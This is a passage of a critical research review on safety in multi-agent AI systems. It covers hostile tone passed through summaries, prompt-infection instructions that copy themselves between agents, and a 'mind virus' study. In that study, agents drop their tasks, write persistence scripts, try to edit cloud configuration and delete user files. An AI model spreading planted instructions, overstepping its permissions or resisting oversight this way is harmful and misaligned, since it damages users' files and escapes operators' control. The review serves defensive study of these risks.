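*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the same thing about agents' capabilities. In its framework, an agent starts with some capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together produce new ones. The agent can reach every capability produced by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Suppose the only rule is that capabilities a and b together produce a forbidden capability f. An agent with only a can never reach f, and neither can an agent with only b, but the two agents together can.

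Spera keeps the example small on purpose and acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known of similar cases. The proof shows that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not how often they do. In 42.6% of the examined records of AI systems using several tools, Spera found steps that need two or more things at once. Most of these steps are presumably harmless, since many ordinary tasks have such joint requirements.

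A filter that reads the whole conversation could catch the curator's address. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested a related idea. Each agent held a table that was harmless alone, such as a list of customer names or purchases, and an attacker questioned the agents in turn and combined their answers. When each agent reasoned by itself, agents running two of the three models blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. They blocked 86% to 90% when they pooled their histories of questions and answers and any one of them could veto a reply. Some of this improvement may come from the veto rather than the pooled history, because the study tested the two together.

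Patil and colleagues also had agents guess the questioner's real aim. This blocked up to 97% of sensitive questions, but the success rate on harmless tasks fell to between 53% and 62%, compared with 64% to 76% for plain reasoning and 66% to 70% for pooling and voting.

In a chat of 40 messages of 100 words each, a per-message filter reads 4,000 words, while a filter that rereads the entire conversation after every message reads 82,000. Each rereading is also another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of its readings, and the errors are independent, it will flag about a third of harmless 40-message chats at least once. The real share should be lower because successive readings overlap heavily. But 40 messages contain 9,880 different sets of three, and an oversensitive filter could mistake many of these harmless combinations for somebody's address.

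### Does topology matter more than the model?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that the safety of a group of agents depends mainly on its topology, meaning who reads whom, in what order, and how the system combines the answers. They argue that topology matters more than the models' size or their alignment, the training that makes them behave as intended.

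Bajaj and colleagues draw their evidence from 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents with fixed instructions, among them a risk manager and a consumer advocate, considered each application in turn, each reading the opinions of those before it. With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the share of applications approved ranged from 36% to 95% depending only on the order of the agents. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 72% to 93%. The agents were the same in every order, so the researchers conclude that the agents' individual alignment can't explain the difference.

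They also argue that larger models make the problem worse. The large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error, while the small ones agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. When the agents worked separately and a judge model combined their answers, the effect of order disappeared. But the small model then approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores.

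Bajaj and colleagues' own results count against part of this. The gap between the most and least generous order shrank from 59 percentage points to about 22 as the model grew. The large model was also still selective as judge, approving 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones. Near-total agreement doesn't prove deference, because copies of a good model often reach the same answer independently. Most importantly, they didn't vary alignment, so their experiment can't show that alignment matters less than topology.

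In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to single agents and to teams, using models with stronger and weaker safety training. Working alone in a web browser, GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful tasks. A team of GPT-4o agents, in which a coordinator passed small steps to four specialists, completed 31%. Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to each specialist handling a click or a form field without knowing its purpose. When the agents could all see the goal and message one another directly, they completed 7%. On coding tasks, a chain was the worst arrangement, at 42.5%, and no topology was safest everywhere.

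The choice of model mattered at least as much. On the browser tasks, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful requests under any division of labour, while Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% in a team with two specialists. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same tasks, with safety training as the strongest predictor of how a lone agent behaved. Harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27% with Llama 70B. Changing only the topology raised the success rate for a Qwen model from 17% to 36%.

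The best support for Bajaj and colleagues comes from research on reliability. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of the runs that had failed after communication faults, while switching to a flat topology rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. But these agents had failed at ordinary tasks because of faulty messages. A better model can't use information that never arrived, and resisting a harmful message that does arrive is a different ability.

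The formula R0 = d × q helps explain why both sides can find evidence. If q is 0.01, an infected agent has to reach more than 100 others before R0 exceeds 1, so topology hardly matters. If q is 0.5, reaching three others is enough. Safety training lowers q and topology largely determines d, but topology can also change q, as it did when the coordinator hid the purpose of a task from the specialists. So Bajaj and colleagues are right that testing an agent in isolation is not enough, even for an operator who thinks the choice of model matters more.

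## Experiments on hostile tone passed between characters

An experimenter would have to compare many hostile runs with many neutral ones to tell whether the villain's insult made the guide rude or the guide was rude by chance. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in simulated discussion threads, and also tested whether hostility persists when agents read a summary.

### Two runs of the same thread

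Each thread started with a real post from Reddit's politics forum, and agents wrote all the replies. The researchers ran every thread twice, telling the first agent to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same instructions both times, to act as engaged users of the forum. The post, the order of the agents and the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random draws, also stayed the same. The researchers did this for 200 posts and left out any that were already toxic, so that toxicity in the post couldn't cause hostile replies.

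The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the simplest topology, a chain of four replies in which each agent answers the one before. A classifier called Detoxify scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as openly toxic. They excluded the first agent's score because they had told it to be hostile, and including it would have made any thread look toxic.

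In some runs, the agents read earlier messages word for word. In others, they read a running summary of fewer than 80 words and the message they were replying to. The researchers had the same model write the summaries and told it to "capture the key points and tone of the discussion". The summaries may have kept the mood partly because of that instruction. A summariser told to record only facts might pass on less hostility, but the researchers didn't test one.

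Using the same random seed for both threads in a pair doesn't remove all chance differences between them. Once the first replies differ, the same random draws produce different words, and the threads can diverge for reasons unrelated to hostility. The result therefore depends on the average over all 200 pairs.

### Measuring open and hidden influence

Wang and colleagues' main measure of influence is the downstream shift, written Δμ:

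Δμ = μ(hostile run) − μ(constructive run)

Here μ is the average toxicity score of the replies from every agent except the first. Suppose the three later replies score 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 in the hostile run, and 0.01 each in the constructive run. Then μ is 0.30 in the hostile run and 0.01 in the constructive run, so the shift is 0.29. The researchers average this shift over all the posts.

The shift includes influence that a filter on the summaries could have caught. To measure what such a filter would miss, the researchers use the sub-threshold propagation gap:

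SPG(τ) = E[tox(x) | tox(M) < τ, hostile] − E[tox(x) | tox(M) < τ, constructive]

M is the running summary, x is the next message, tox is the toxicity score, τ is the filter's threshold and E means "the average of". The researchers keep only the cases in which the summary scored below the threshold, then compare what agents wrote next in the hostile and constructive runs.

If the gap is above zero, hostile runs led to more toxic replies even when a filter would have passed the summary. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. But a positive gap doesn't prove that the summary caused the hostility, because the agent may also have read something else.

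### What the later agents wrote

None of the summaries in the main experiment reached the threshold of 0.5. They averaged 0.085 in the hostile runs and 0.0007 in the constructive ones. The messages that followed them averaged 0.141 and 0.001, respectively. The downstream shift was 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.226), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The most toxic 5% of replies scored above 0.93, so a minority of openly hostile replies probably accounts for much of the 0.141 average. A per-message filter with the same threshold would catch those replies and usually the first agent's insult, but it would pass the summary in between. In one of the researchers' examples, the original message scores above 0.9, the summary turns it into a neutral description of a conflict, and the next agent writes an openly toxic reply. In another, the summary drops the insults but keeps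 the division of people into "us" and "them".

However, the agents in this experiment also read the parent message. The second agent in the chain read the insult itself as well as the summary, so the gap of 0.140 can't show which of them provoked its reply. Wang and colleagues also ran the chain under other visibility rules:

| What the later agents read | Downstream shift | Gap | Toxicity of the last reply |
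|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | No summary | 0.143 |
| Parent message only | 0.166 | No summary | 0.017 |
| Summary and parent message | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 |
| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.033 |

Adding the summary to the parent message barely changed the shift, but it raised the score of the last reply. When agents read only the parent message, the last reply scored 0.017 on average, so the quarrel had almost ended. When they also read the summary, it scored 0.147, about the same as with the full transcript. The summary seems to have kept the quarrel going after agents could no longer see the insult itself.

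This is better evidence for memory laundering than the gap of 0.140, because the agents could read the parent message in both cases. It isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the comparison or give a margin of error for it. Since the two shifts are nearly equal, the earlier replies must also have been more toxic when agents had no summary, which is harder to explain.

The last row of the table comes closest to the situation of the guide in the castle, who read the summary and the user's question but not the insult. However, the figures in that row are inconsistent. Every summary passed the filter here too, so the shift and the gap should be averages over much the same replies, yet the gap is eight times as large. Wang and colleagues also report that the top 5% of replies in these hostile runs scored at least 0.68. Those replies alone would bring the average to at least 0.034,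 almost three times the reported shift. The constructive runs elsewhere in the study averaged about 0.001, too little to explain the difference. A summary alone may well pass on some hostility, but these figures don't reliably show how much.

The claim that the result holds for much stricter filters has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues report that at least 99% of summaries would pass even with a threshold of 0.03. If that is true and the rest scored below 0.5, the average score for summaries in the hostile runs could be at most about 0.035, but they report 0.085. If the average is right, a stricter threshold would have caught some of the summaries.

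### Longer chains and wider threads

Hostility also spread in threads with other shapes, though the average effect was smaller. Agents in these runs could read all earlier messages. The shift was 0.107 in a tree where each message had three replies, and 0.025 in a wider thread where each had five. When the hostile agent wrote several messages instead of one, the shifts rose to 0.225 and 0.060. Every shift was statistically significant.

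Branching lowers the average hostility of a thread, which Wang and colleagues describe as dilution, but it also adds messages. If the tree had 40 messages, as their description of its shape implies, its 39 scored replies had a total excess toxicity of about 4.2 (39 × 0.107), compared with about 0.8 for the three scored replies in the chain. On that count, the tree had about five times as much excess toxicity in total. An operator who wants to know how many hostile messages people will see should therefore look at the total as well as the average.

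The researchers repeated the summary experiment on a tree and found a gap of 0.049 and a shift of 0.039. Agents also read the parent message in this version, so it has the same weakness as the main experiment.

### Cleaning messages before or after summarising

Wang and colleagues tested four safeguards at different points in the loop. Two protect the summary. Rewriting replaces a finished summary that scores above 0.5, and gating is meant to keep toxic messages out of the summary. The other two are write gates, one of which redacts toxic messages while the other rewrites them.

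| Safeguard on GPT-4o mini | Downstream shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite a toxic summary | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Keep toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Redact toxic messages before storage | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storage | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

According to the researchers, cleaning a finished summary comes too late because the summariser has already turned the insult into milder language that the cleaning step's classifier does not flag. They advise sanitising before summarising.

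The write gate's advantage may come from what it protects rather than from its timing. It cleans the message itself, which the next agent reads as its parent, so it protects both the parent message and the summary. The other safeguards protect only the summary. The result for gating supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues define their gate as skipping a toxic message before the summariser sees it, so it also acts early, yet it left most of the gap in place.

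The 85% fall in the shift with rewriting is also puzzling, because no summary in the unprotected runs scored above 0.5, so a rewriter with that threshold should have had nothing to rewrite. Something else probably differed between the runs. The agents in the protected runs may not have read the parent message, since their summaries had average scores close to those in the summary-only experiment. In that case rewriting made little difference, as expected if it never acted, but the contrast between gating and the write gates becomes hard to explain.

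An operator can follow the advice without settling this question, because cleaning a message before storage covers both paths. How cleaning affects the quality of the conversation is less clear. Wang and colleagues set out to keep the conversation coherent, relevant and well written, but report no scores for any of these. Redacting the villain's worst lines could leave the other characters answering a placeholder. The gate would also have missed the insult in the castle, which scored below the filter's threshold.

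### A weaker result on Llama

The researchers also tested safeguards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose weights they could retrain. With no safeguard, the last reply scored 0.121 on average and the shift was 0.130. An output filter reduced the last reply's score to 0.020 and the shift to 0.061, but the gap barely changed, from 0.015 to 0.014. Wang and colleagues conclude that the filter removes visible hostility but not the hidden influence.

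The gap of 0.015 is too weak to support that conclusion. It was less than two standard errors from zero (the standard error was 0.008), and the filter had almost nothing to remove. The gap was also about a tenth of the one on GPT-4o mini, a difference the researchers attribute to Llama's stronger safety training.

They also describe the output filter in two incompatible ways. In one, it replaces any toxic message before the software stores or summarises it, which would make it the same as the redacting write gate that worked so well on GPT-4o mini. In the other, it acts only on the final reply, so it couldn't stop earlier agents from being hostile. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against filtering messages as agents write them.

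Retraining gave a clearer result, roughly halving both the last reply's toxicity and the shift. The researchers used direct preference optimisation on about 4,000 pairs of replies, with each pair taken from the same point in the hostile and constructive runs. They trained the model to prefer the reply from the constructive run even when its context was hostile. Retraining changes how readily an agent adopts a hostile tone, whereas a gate controls what the agent reads.

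The two kinds of safeguard also worked well together. Rewriting toxic messages and summaries reduced the shift to 0.011, and adding the training reduced it to 0.006. With all three measures in place, the cutoff score for the most toxic 5% of replies fell from 0.90 to 0.10.

All these numbers come from Detoxify, a classifier that may miss sarcasm or flag a reply that repeats an insult in order to object to it. The researchers acknowledge that other classifiers and human readers should check the numbers, and that short simulated threads leave out the tools and longer histories of real products. Both models are small and date from 2024.

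### Simulated forums

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* describes a simulated forum in which every agent has a personality. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) gave 30 agents profiles based on survey data and the traits of real Reddit users, then had them post and comment on subjects such as abortion and climate change. They scored every message with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The toxicity of a message and that of its reply had a rank correlation of 0.39, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well two orderings agree. Fidone and colleagues take this as proof that the agents influenced one another.

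A correlation can't establish that. Each commenting agent read both the message it was answering and the post that started the thread. A post about abortion could make both the message and the reply more heated, even if the message had no effect on the reply. The correlation also gives no special weight to openly hostile messages, so it may partly reflect small differences between harmless ones.

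The researchers told the agents to adjust their toxic language to the information they received, because this produced the most realistic range of toxicity. An agent that answered rudeness with rudeness may therefore have been following instructions. The researchers also chose a model without the usual restrictions on such language.

The software chose which message an agent would answer, mostly according to how recent it was, so hostile agents seeking out hostile threads can't explain the result. In a real forum, hostile people might do this, which would produce a correlation without any contagion.

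A second simulation gives better evidence. Fidone and colleagues put the five most toxic agents in a smaller forum with the least toxic one. The agents, including the mildest, became more toxic than they had been in the mixed forum. Agents picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again. This could explain the mildest agent's rise, but it would have lowered the scores of the other five. The agents' profiles hadn't changed, so the likely cause is the change in which other agents they were grouped with. However, the researchers describe only one simulation of this kind.

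Their software could test contagion more directly, because it runs each simulation a second time with moderation and keeps everything else the same. In one version, an agent that writes something toxic receives a warning and remembers it. If an agent that has received no warning also becomes milder, the only possible cause is that it read milder messages. The researchers show one thread in which this happened, but their overall results combine such indirect effects with the direct effect of the warnings. Warnings tailored to each agent reduced total toxicity by 8% to 11% in four of five runs and did not reduce it in the other. Banning agents after their second toxic message removed about half of the toxicity, but also 45% of the content.

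Hostile text in an agent's context can matter even when no other agent wrote it. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) modelled agents on 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US election on X. Each agent replied to a tweet that the real person had answered. Agents given only the person's political leaning wrote few toxic replies. Toxicity appeared when agents instead received the person's profile and 30 past tweets, and those running Google's models exceeded the human rate of about 5%. Most models also tended to write replies more toxic than the typical tweet they had read.

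The researchers presented the tweets as the agent's own and told it that they demonstrated its personality and tone, which encouraged it to imitate them. The agents were therefore not picking up a tone from someone else. The comparison with past tweets may also exaggerate the effect, because a reply to a political opponent is likely to be sharper than an average tweet. The finding is more relevant to the villain than to the guide, because a villain that rereads its own insults in the transcript has a growing set of examples to copy and may become more hostile without any influence from the other characters.

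In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had two agents debate a controversial topic, each trying to convince the other. In some debates, one agent was toxic. With Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, debates averaged 8.3 rounds when both agents were civil and 20.1 when one was extremely toxic. With OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model, the average rose from 7.7 to 13.4. The still larger Llama 3.1 405B refused too often to produce enough extremely toxic debates, but moderate toxicity lengthened its debates by 25%. The researchers suggest that larger models are less affected by hostility, although the three models also differ in developer and training.

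They also found that the toxic agent won more often than its opponent. Neither the length of a debate nor its winner shows whether the civil agent became rude. But a civil agent that concedes to a toxic one has still changed its output because of what the other agent wrote, and a toxicity classifier would not flag a polite concession.

### What playing a character changes

In these experiments, only the agents in the simulated forum played much of a character. A persona might make the villain write worse things, and it might also change how the guide reacts to them. Research on personas has mostly measured what a single character writes to a user.

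*The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to play villains makes it less safe. The researchers trained a small Llama model on role-playing dialogue and varied the share that came from 21 villains between 0% and 50%. As the share rose, the model did worse on tests of offensiveness and bias but better on tests of role-playing. The safety tests were multiple-choice questions, so they measure the model's judgement more than the insults it would write in a scene. The researchers also argue that villains are most dangerous when the user's request fits the character, such as asking the Joker how to make a bomb.

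This influence comes from training, which changes the model itself, rather than from messages. One model may play every character in a chat. If the castle's operator trained a model on villains and then used it for the whole cast, the guide might become less safe without reading any of the villain's messages. Tang and colleagues didn't test that, but an observer could easily mistake it for contagion. Wang and colleagues' comparison would avoid this mistake because the same model writes the replies in both runs.

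A persona's effect on safety can also wear off. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They made harmful and harmless requests at ten points in each conversation. At the start, the characters were more likely than the same models without a persona to help with harmful requests, and they also refused more harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more harmful requests and came to resemble the models without a persona.

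The characters became safer largely because the models stopped playing them. Their style and knowledge of their own background also faded, more quickly when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when the user interviewed them about themselves. When asked early on how to kill someone painfully, one model playing Lestat described how to strike a pressure point. After 102 rounds, it refused outright. A long conversation with a villain might therefore become less dangerous, provided that the user does nothing to keep the villain in character. Other characters in a group chat could keep it in character by addressing it as a villain on every turn, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues only tested conversations between a user and a single character.

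Conversations with AI companions seem to show the opposite trend. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions in 1,300 invented situations. Another model played the user, with instructions to press for a particular harmful behaviour such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. The companion behaved unsafely in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones.

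More turns give a companion more chances to fail, so this doesn't mean that each turn is riskier than the last. If each turn carried an independent 9.8% risk of failure, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain a failure. The actual figure is lower, perhaps because some models and situations stay safe while others fail quickly. The results are also compatible with those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who tested characters after a friendly interview or a series of ordinary tasks, whereas the simulated user in *CompanionSafe* pushed for harm from the beginning.

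The differences between models were much larger than the effect of conversation length. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-4o mini was unsafe 36.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 3.8%. GPT-4o mini is the model in which Wang and colleagues found their largest effects. Liao and colleagues didn't measure whether a model picks up hostility from another agent, but a newer model that resists a manipulative user so much better may also resist a hostile agent, so the shift of 0.168 can't be assumed to apply to current models.

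An AI companion can also be too agreeable. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the companion app Replika by having a language model play nine users, some with depression or an eating disorder and one from a misogynistic online community. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. Replika often mirrored or normalised what the user had written about self-harm, extreme dieting or violent fantasies. Its tone was mostly curious or caring, and almost never disapproving.

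Here one language model is responding to another, and the mirroring resembles contamination. But Juneja and Lomidze had no matching conversations with untroubled users, so they can't say how many of the harmful replies the simulated users caused. Their results still show a weakness in measuring contamination by toxicity alone, because a warm reply that encourages somebody to skip meals would probably get a low score from Detoxify. So would a guide that cheerfully joined in the villain's contempt for the curator.

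### A missing test with several characters

None of the four persona studies makes one character hostile and measures the effect on another. Each scores one character and treats any other speaker as a source of prompts. The experiments with groups of agents don't test this either. Wang and colleagues varied one agent's hostility and scored the rest, but the rest were generic forum users. Fidone and colleagues gave every agent a personality and scored them all, but didn't assign hostility to one agent and compare the others' replies with and without it.

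A direct test could combine the two designs. In the castle, an experimenter would tell the villain to be cruel in one run and gloomy in the other, and score only the historian and the guide. Repeating both runs with the guide as an ordinary assistant would show whether playing a character makes an agent more or less likely to pick up the villain's tone. The experimenter would also have to keep the visibility rule the same within each pair of runs, and include one version in which the guide reads the summary but not the insult.

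It's unclear whether characters would be easier to provoke than plain assistants. They start out less safe, which suggests they would be. But agents with agreeable personalities wrote less toxic messages in Fidone and colleagues' forum (the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was −0.32), so a guide whose instructions describe it as patient might stay polite for longer than an assistant with no instructions about its temper. The forum results don't settle this, because they show how agreeable agents behave on average, not how they respond to an insult.

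## Experiments on instructions, private data and unsafe plans passed between agents

A hostile tone can spread between agents even if none has been told to spread it, but a planted instruction spreads only if an agent repeats it or other agents can read the original. The instruction does harm only if an agent acts on it. Researchers can measure these actions more directly than tone, because they can check whether an agent sent a message, changed a file or ran a command.

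### Planted instructions in 2024

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested whether an instruction hidden in an email, a PDF or a web page could travel down a chain of agents. The first agent read the document and passed material to the others, which had roles such as summariser, editor and writer. They combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack: scams, links to malware and false content. They counted an attack as successful only if the last agent produced the malicious output without revealing the instruction behind it. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now far out of date, so the study is a better guide to how such instructions travel than to how often they would succeed today.

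The results depended heavily on how much of the message history each agent could read. When agents read only part of it, an instruction that didn't copy itself often failed to get past the second agent. Self-copying instructions went further, but their success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent read everything. If one agent fails to pass an instruction on, the agents after it can still read the original only if they share the full history.

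The attacks succeeded less often on GPT-3.5, mostly because it carried out the instructions poorly. Among failed self-copying attacks, GPT-4o ignored the instruction in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 9%. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing, produced an error or copied the text incompletely. A model that resists attacks more often can therefore still be more dangerous if it carries them out competently when it doesn't resist.

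Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs. One agent started with the instruction, which reached everyone in a town of 10 after 4.7 turns and everyone in a town of 50 after about 10.7. They conclude that the instruction spreads more efficiently in larger populations, but pairing alone would make the number of turns increase more slowly than the population. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of carriers can at most double each turn, so the minimum is four turns for 10 agents and only six for 50.

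The town's agents reread only three memories at a time. The software chose these partly by an importance score that a model assigned. The instruction spread through the town only when it also manipulated that score. Otherwise, memories with higher scores displaced it, and it disappeared after about three turns. Software that decides what an agent remembers is in effect part of the visibility rule, and the planted text could influence which memories this software chose.

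The researchers then tried labelling every message with the name of the agent that wrote it, much as Google's kit does when it recasts other agents' messages as reported speech. On its own, labelling lowered the success rate of attacks by only 5%. A model can still follow an instruction even when it can identify the source as another agent or a stranger's email.

Labelling worked much better when combined with other defences. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time when the software also instructed each agent never to modify the user's instructions, and 16% of the time when it instead repeated the user's instructions around each agent's message. Combining labels with marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish users' text from agents' text, stopped every attack.

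That perfect score calls for some caution, because marking alone had also stopped every attack at first. Once the researchers found a way round it, 76% of attacks succeeded. They wrote their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones can defeat defences like labelling.

### A team of six coding agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and gave the agents real tasks, which they could abandon. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic and the other two belonged to its fellowship programme, which matters because the most resistant model they tested was made by Anthropic.

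In the first experiment, six agents ran for 30 turns each. Five were ordinary coding agents that shared a software project, where they took tasks from a queue, edited files, ran commands and messaged one another. The sixth had instructions to believe in a cause and spread it, and could only send messages. Two of the causes, the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The others were the global dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans.

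The researchers compared two topologies. In the fully connected topology, the sixth agent could message all the others. In the two-hop topology, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest, so the cause could reach the others only if that agent took it up and recruited them.

Each coding agent had a private memory file. At the end of a run, the software warned it that a context wipe was coming and gave it one more turn to write down what mattered. Another model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the cause. They chose this measure because scoring the conversations or questioning the agents afterwards gave noisier results. It misses any agent that went along with the cause for a while and didn't record it. An agent can also score low without having resisted the cause. DeepSeek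 V3.2 scored low on AI welfare, apparently because it failed to write to its file.

In the fully connected group, AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The benign causes spread much more widely, including among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5.

An automated search produced the sixth agent's instructions by keeping the versions that spread best. For the harmful causes, the researchers ran this search against Gemini 3 Flash, which may exaggerate the difference between Gemini and the other models. They had first tried it against Claude Haiku 4.5, where it always failed, so Haiku's resistance, at least, isn't just a result of attacks designed for another model.

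In the two-hop layout, adoption was low for every kind of cause. The first agent persuaded sometimes recruited others, but usually did not. The search for instructions had used only the fully connected group, so instructions developed for the two-hop layout might have spread further. Much of the spread in the connected group came directly from the original agent, and an agent that argues for a cause continuously recruits more persistently than a newly persuaded one that also has code to write.

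Agents that adopted a cause acted on it. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, which they couldn't do because they had no email. In a run where the cause was AI supremacy, agents on Gemini 3 Flash dropped their tasks and wrote scripts to keep the cause going. One of them tried to write to a cloud service's configuration data. Such an attempt occurred in only one of 20 runs, but scripts for persistence were much more common. Agents also often discussed converting or "purging" those that hadn't joined, even in conversations between two agents that had both started without the cause.

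### A chain of agents with no memory of the conversation

The coding agents could sustain a cause by repeating it to one another. To test whether an idea could survive without this repetition, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran agents in a chain. Two agents interacted for ten turns each. If the second became infected with the idea, the software wiped its context and paired it with a new agent, and the process repeated. Only files on the agent's own computer carried over.

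The most important of these files was the instruction file, which the agent could edit and which the software copied into the agent's standing instructions every time the agent started. This design comes from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. The researchers began each chain by putting the message in the first agent's instruction file.

Beliefs tended to change as they passed between agents. Some messages kept spreading just as well through ten agents but lost their original point. A message about the rights of AI systems became a general promise to treat other minds as real, and one about American dominance became a note that the agents depended on the computer system they ran on. The agents rephrased what they read and mixed it with the advice about being helpful that was already in their instruction files. Messages changed less when they included an instruction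 to copy them word for word. No harmful belief spread between agents running Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers then tested messages that asked agents to create a text file promoting a cryptocurrency, secretly change a programming tool so that it marked the user's files, delete files from the user's home folder, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the rates of spread stayed roughly constant. A fifth message, meant to make agents send out secrets, failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

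Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected every harmful ideology but could still be persuaded to delete a user's files. The successful messages presented the actions they requested as useful, and the one about deletion described it as tidying a shared machine. An agent can therefore do harm without accepting a harmful goal if the action looks like ordinary maintenance.

The researchers also recorded where transmission broke down:

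| Who passed the message on | Next agent infected | Sender failed to pass it on | Receiver didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent with the message in its instruction file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent with the message in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Among the later agents, 88% had stored the message in their instruction file and 12% had stored it elsewhere. Across both groups, an infected agent infected the next one about half the time, so the message would keep spreading (R0 above 1) if each carrier met more than two new agents. If every carrier had stored it in another file, that threshold would have been about six. Agents that stored it elsewhere may have been less convinced to begin with, but the table still suggests that an operator could slow this kind of spread by not letting agents edit their own standing instructions.

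Resistance again varied by model, but the ranking was different. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the first agent refused. It deleted the message from its own instruction file and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models were generally harder to infect, but an operator couldn't infer a particular model's resistance from its ability or from its response to a different kind of message.

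The spread also depended on the agents' circumstances. Agents with an empty instruction file were the easiest to infect. Those with coding tasks were harder, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and forgot to pass the message on. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted incoming messages less.

The variation most relevant to chats between AI characters gave the receiving agent one of five personas, including a pirate and a zen master. The persona did not protect the agent. In one published conversation, the pirate agrees to install the unknown software and copies the whole message into its instructions, in pirate dialect throughout. Being in character would probably not make the villain or the guide in the castle any safer.

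The researchers also built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an infected agent had to write a post that would infect a reader. Some posts infected the first reader, but the second hop was again the obstacle, and long searches found no post that led to a second infection. The newly infected agents' own posts were too diluted, and readers had many others to look at. The researchers made limited further progress only by adding conventional malware that rewrote the agent's instructions directly. This fits their analysis of posts on the real Moltbook, where they found no clear case of a message spreading from agent to agent over several hops.

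Over 20 hops in the chain, some agents also altered the message before storing it, and a few of the altered versions infected new agents more often than the original did. The researchers had deleted every file except the instruction file between meetings to make the changes easy to follow, so more infectious versions may arise less readily in ordinary use.

### A warning in one paragraph

The researchers then added a short paragraph to the receiving agents' instructions. It explained that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that one sign of such an idea is a request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent. It told agents not to comply and to help stop the spread. A model wrote the paragraph in one attempt, and nobody refined it.

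With this warning, none of the four action messages spread. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its instructions, so the protection passed from agent to agent.

A defence may look strong only because nobody has tried to beat it, as happened with marking in 2024. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore reran their automated search against warned agents and let it use the full record of each failure. The search produced more than 150 messages over 15 generations, and none spread beyond the first hop. Most failed to persuade the first agent. In a few cases that agent carried out the action but refused to pass the message on.

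They ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the search kept producing messages containing an explicit request to spread them. In these experiments, messages without such a request soon stopped spreading, so the warning targeted something that every successful message contained. The researchers accept that a more sophisticated attack might persuade an agent to ignore its instructions, including the warning. They also cite *Thought Virus* (March 2026), which concerns one agent covertly shifting another's dispositions through apparently harmless conversation. A warning about explicit requests would probably do little against that kind of transfer.

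The warning might also make agents refuse legitimate requests. A manager agent may reasonably ask a specialist to change a setting and tell the others to do the same, which fits the warning's description of a mind virus. The tests didn't include requests like this, though trials of other safeguards have measured how much those safeguards reduce cooperation.

### Taking over an unsafe plan

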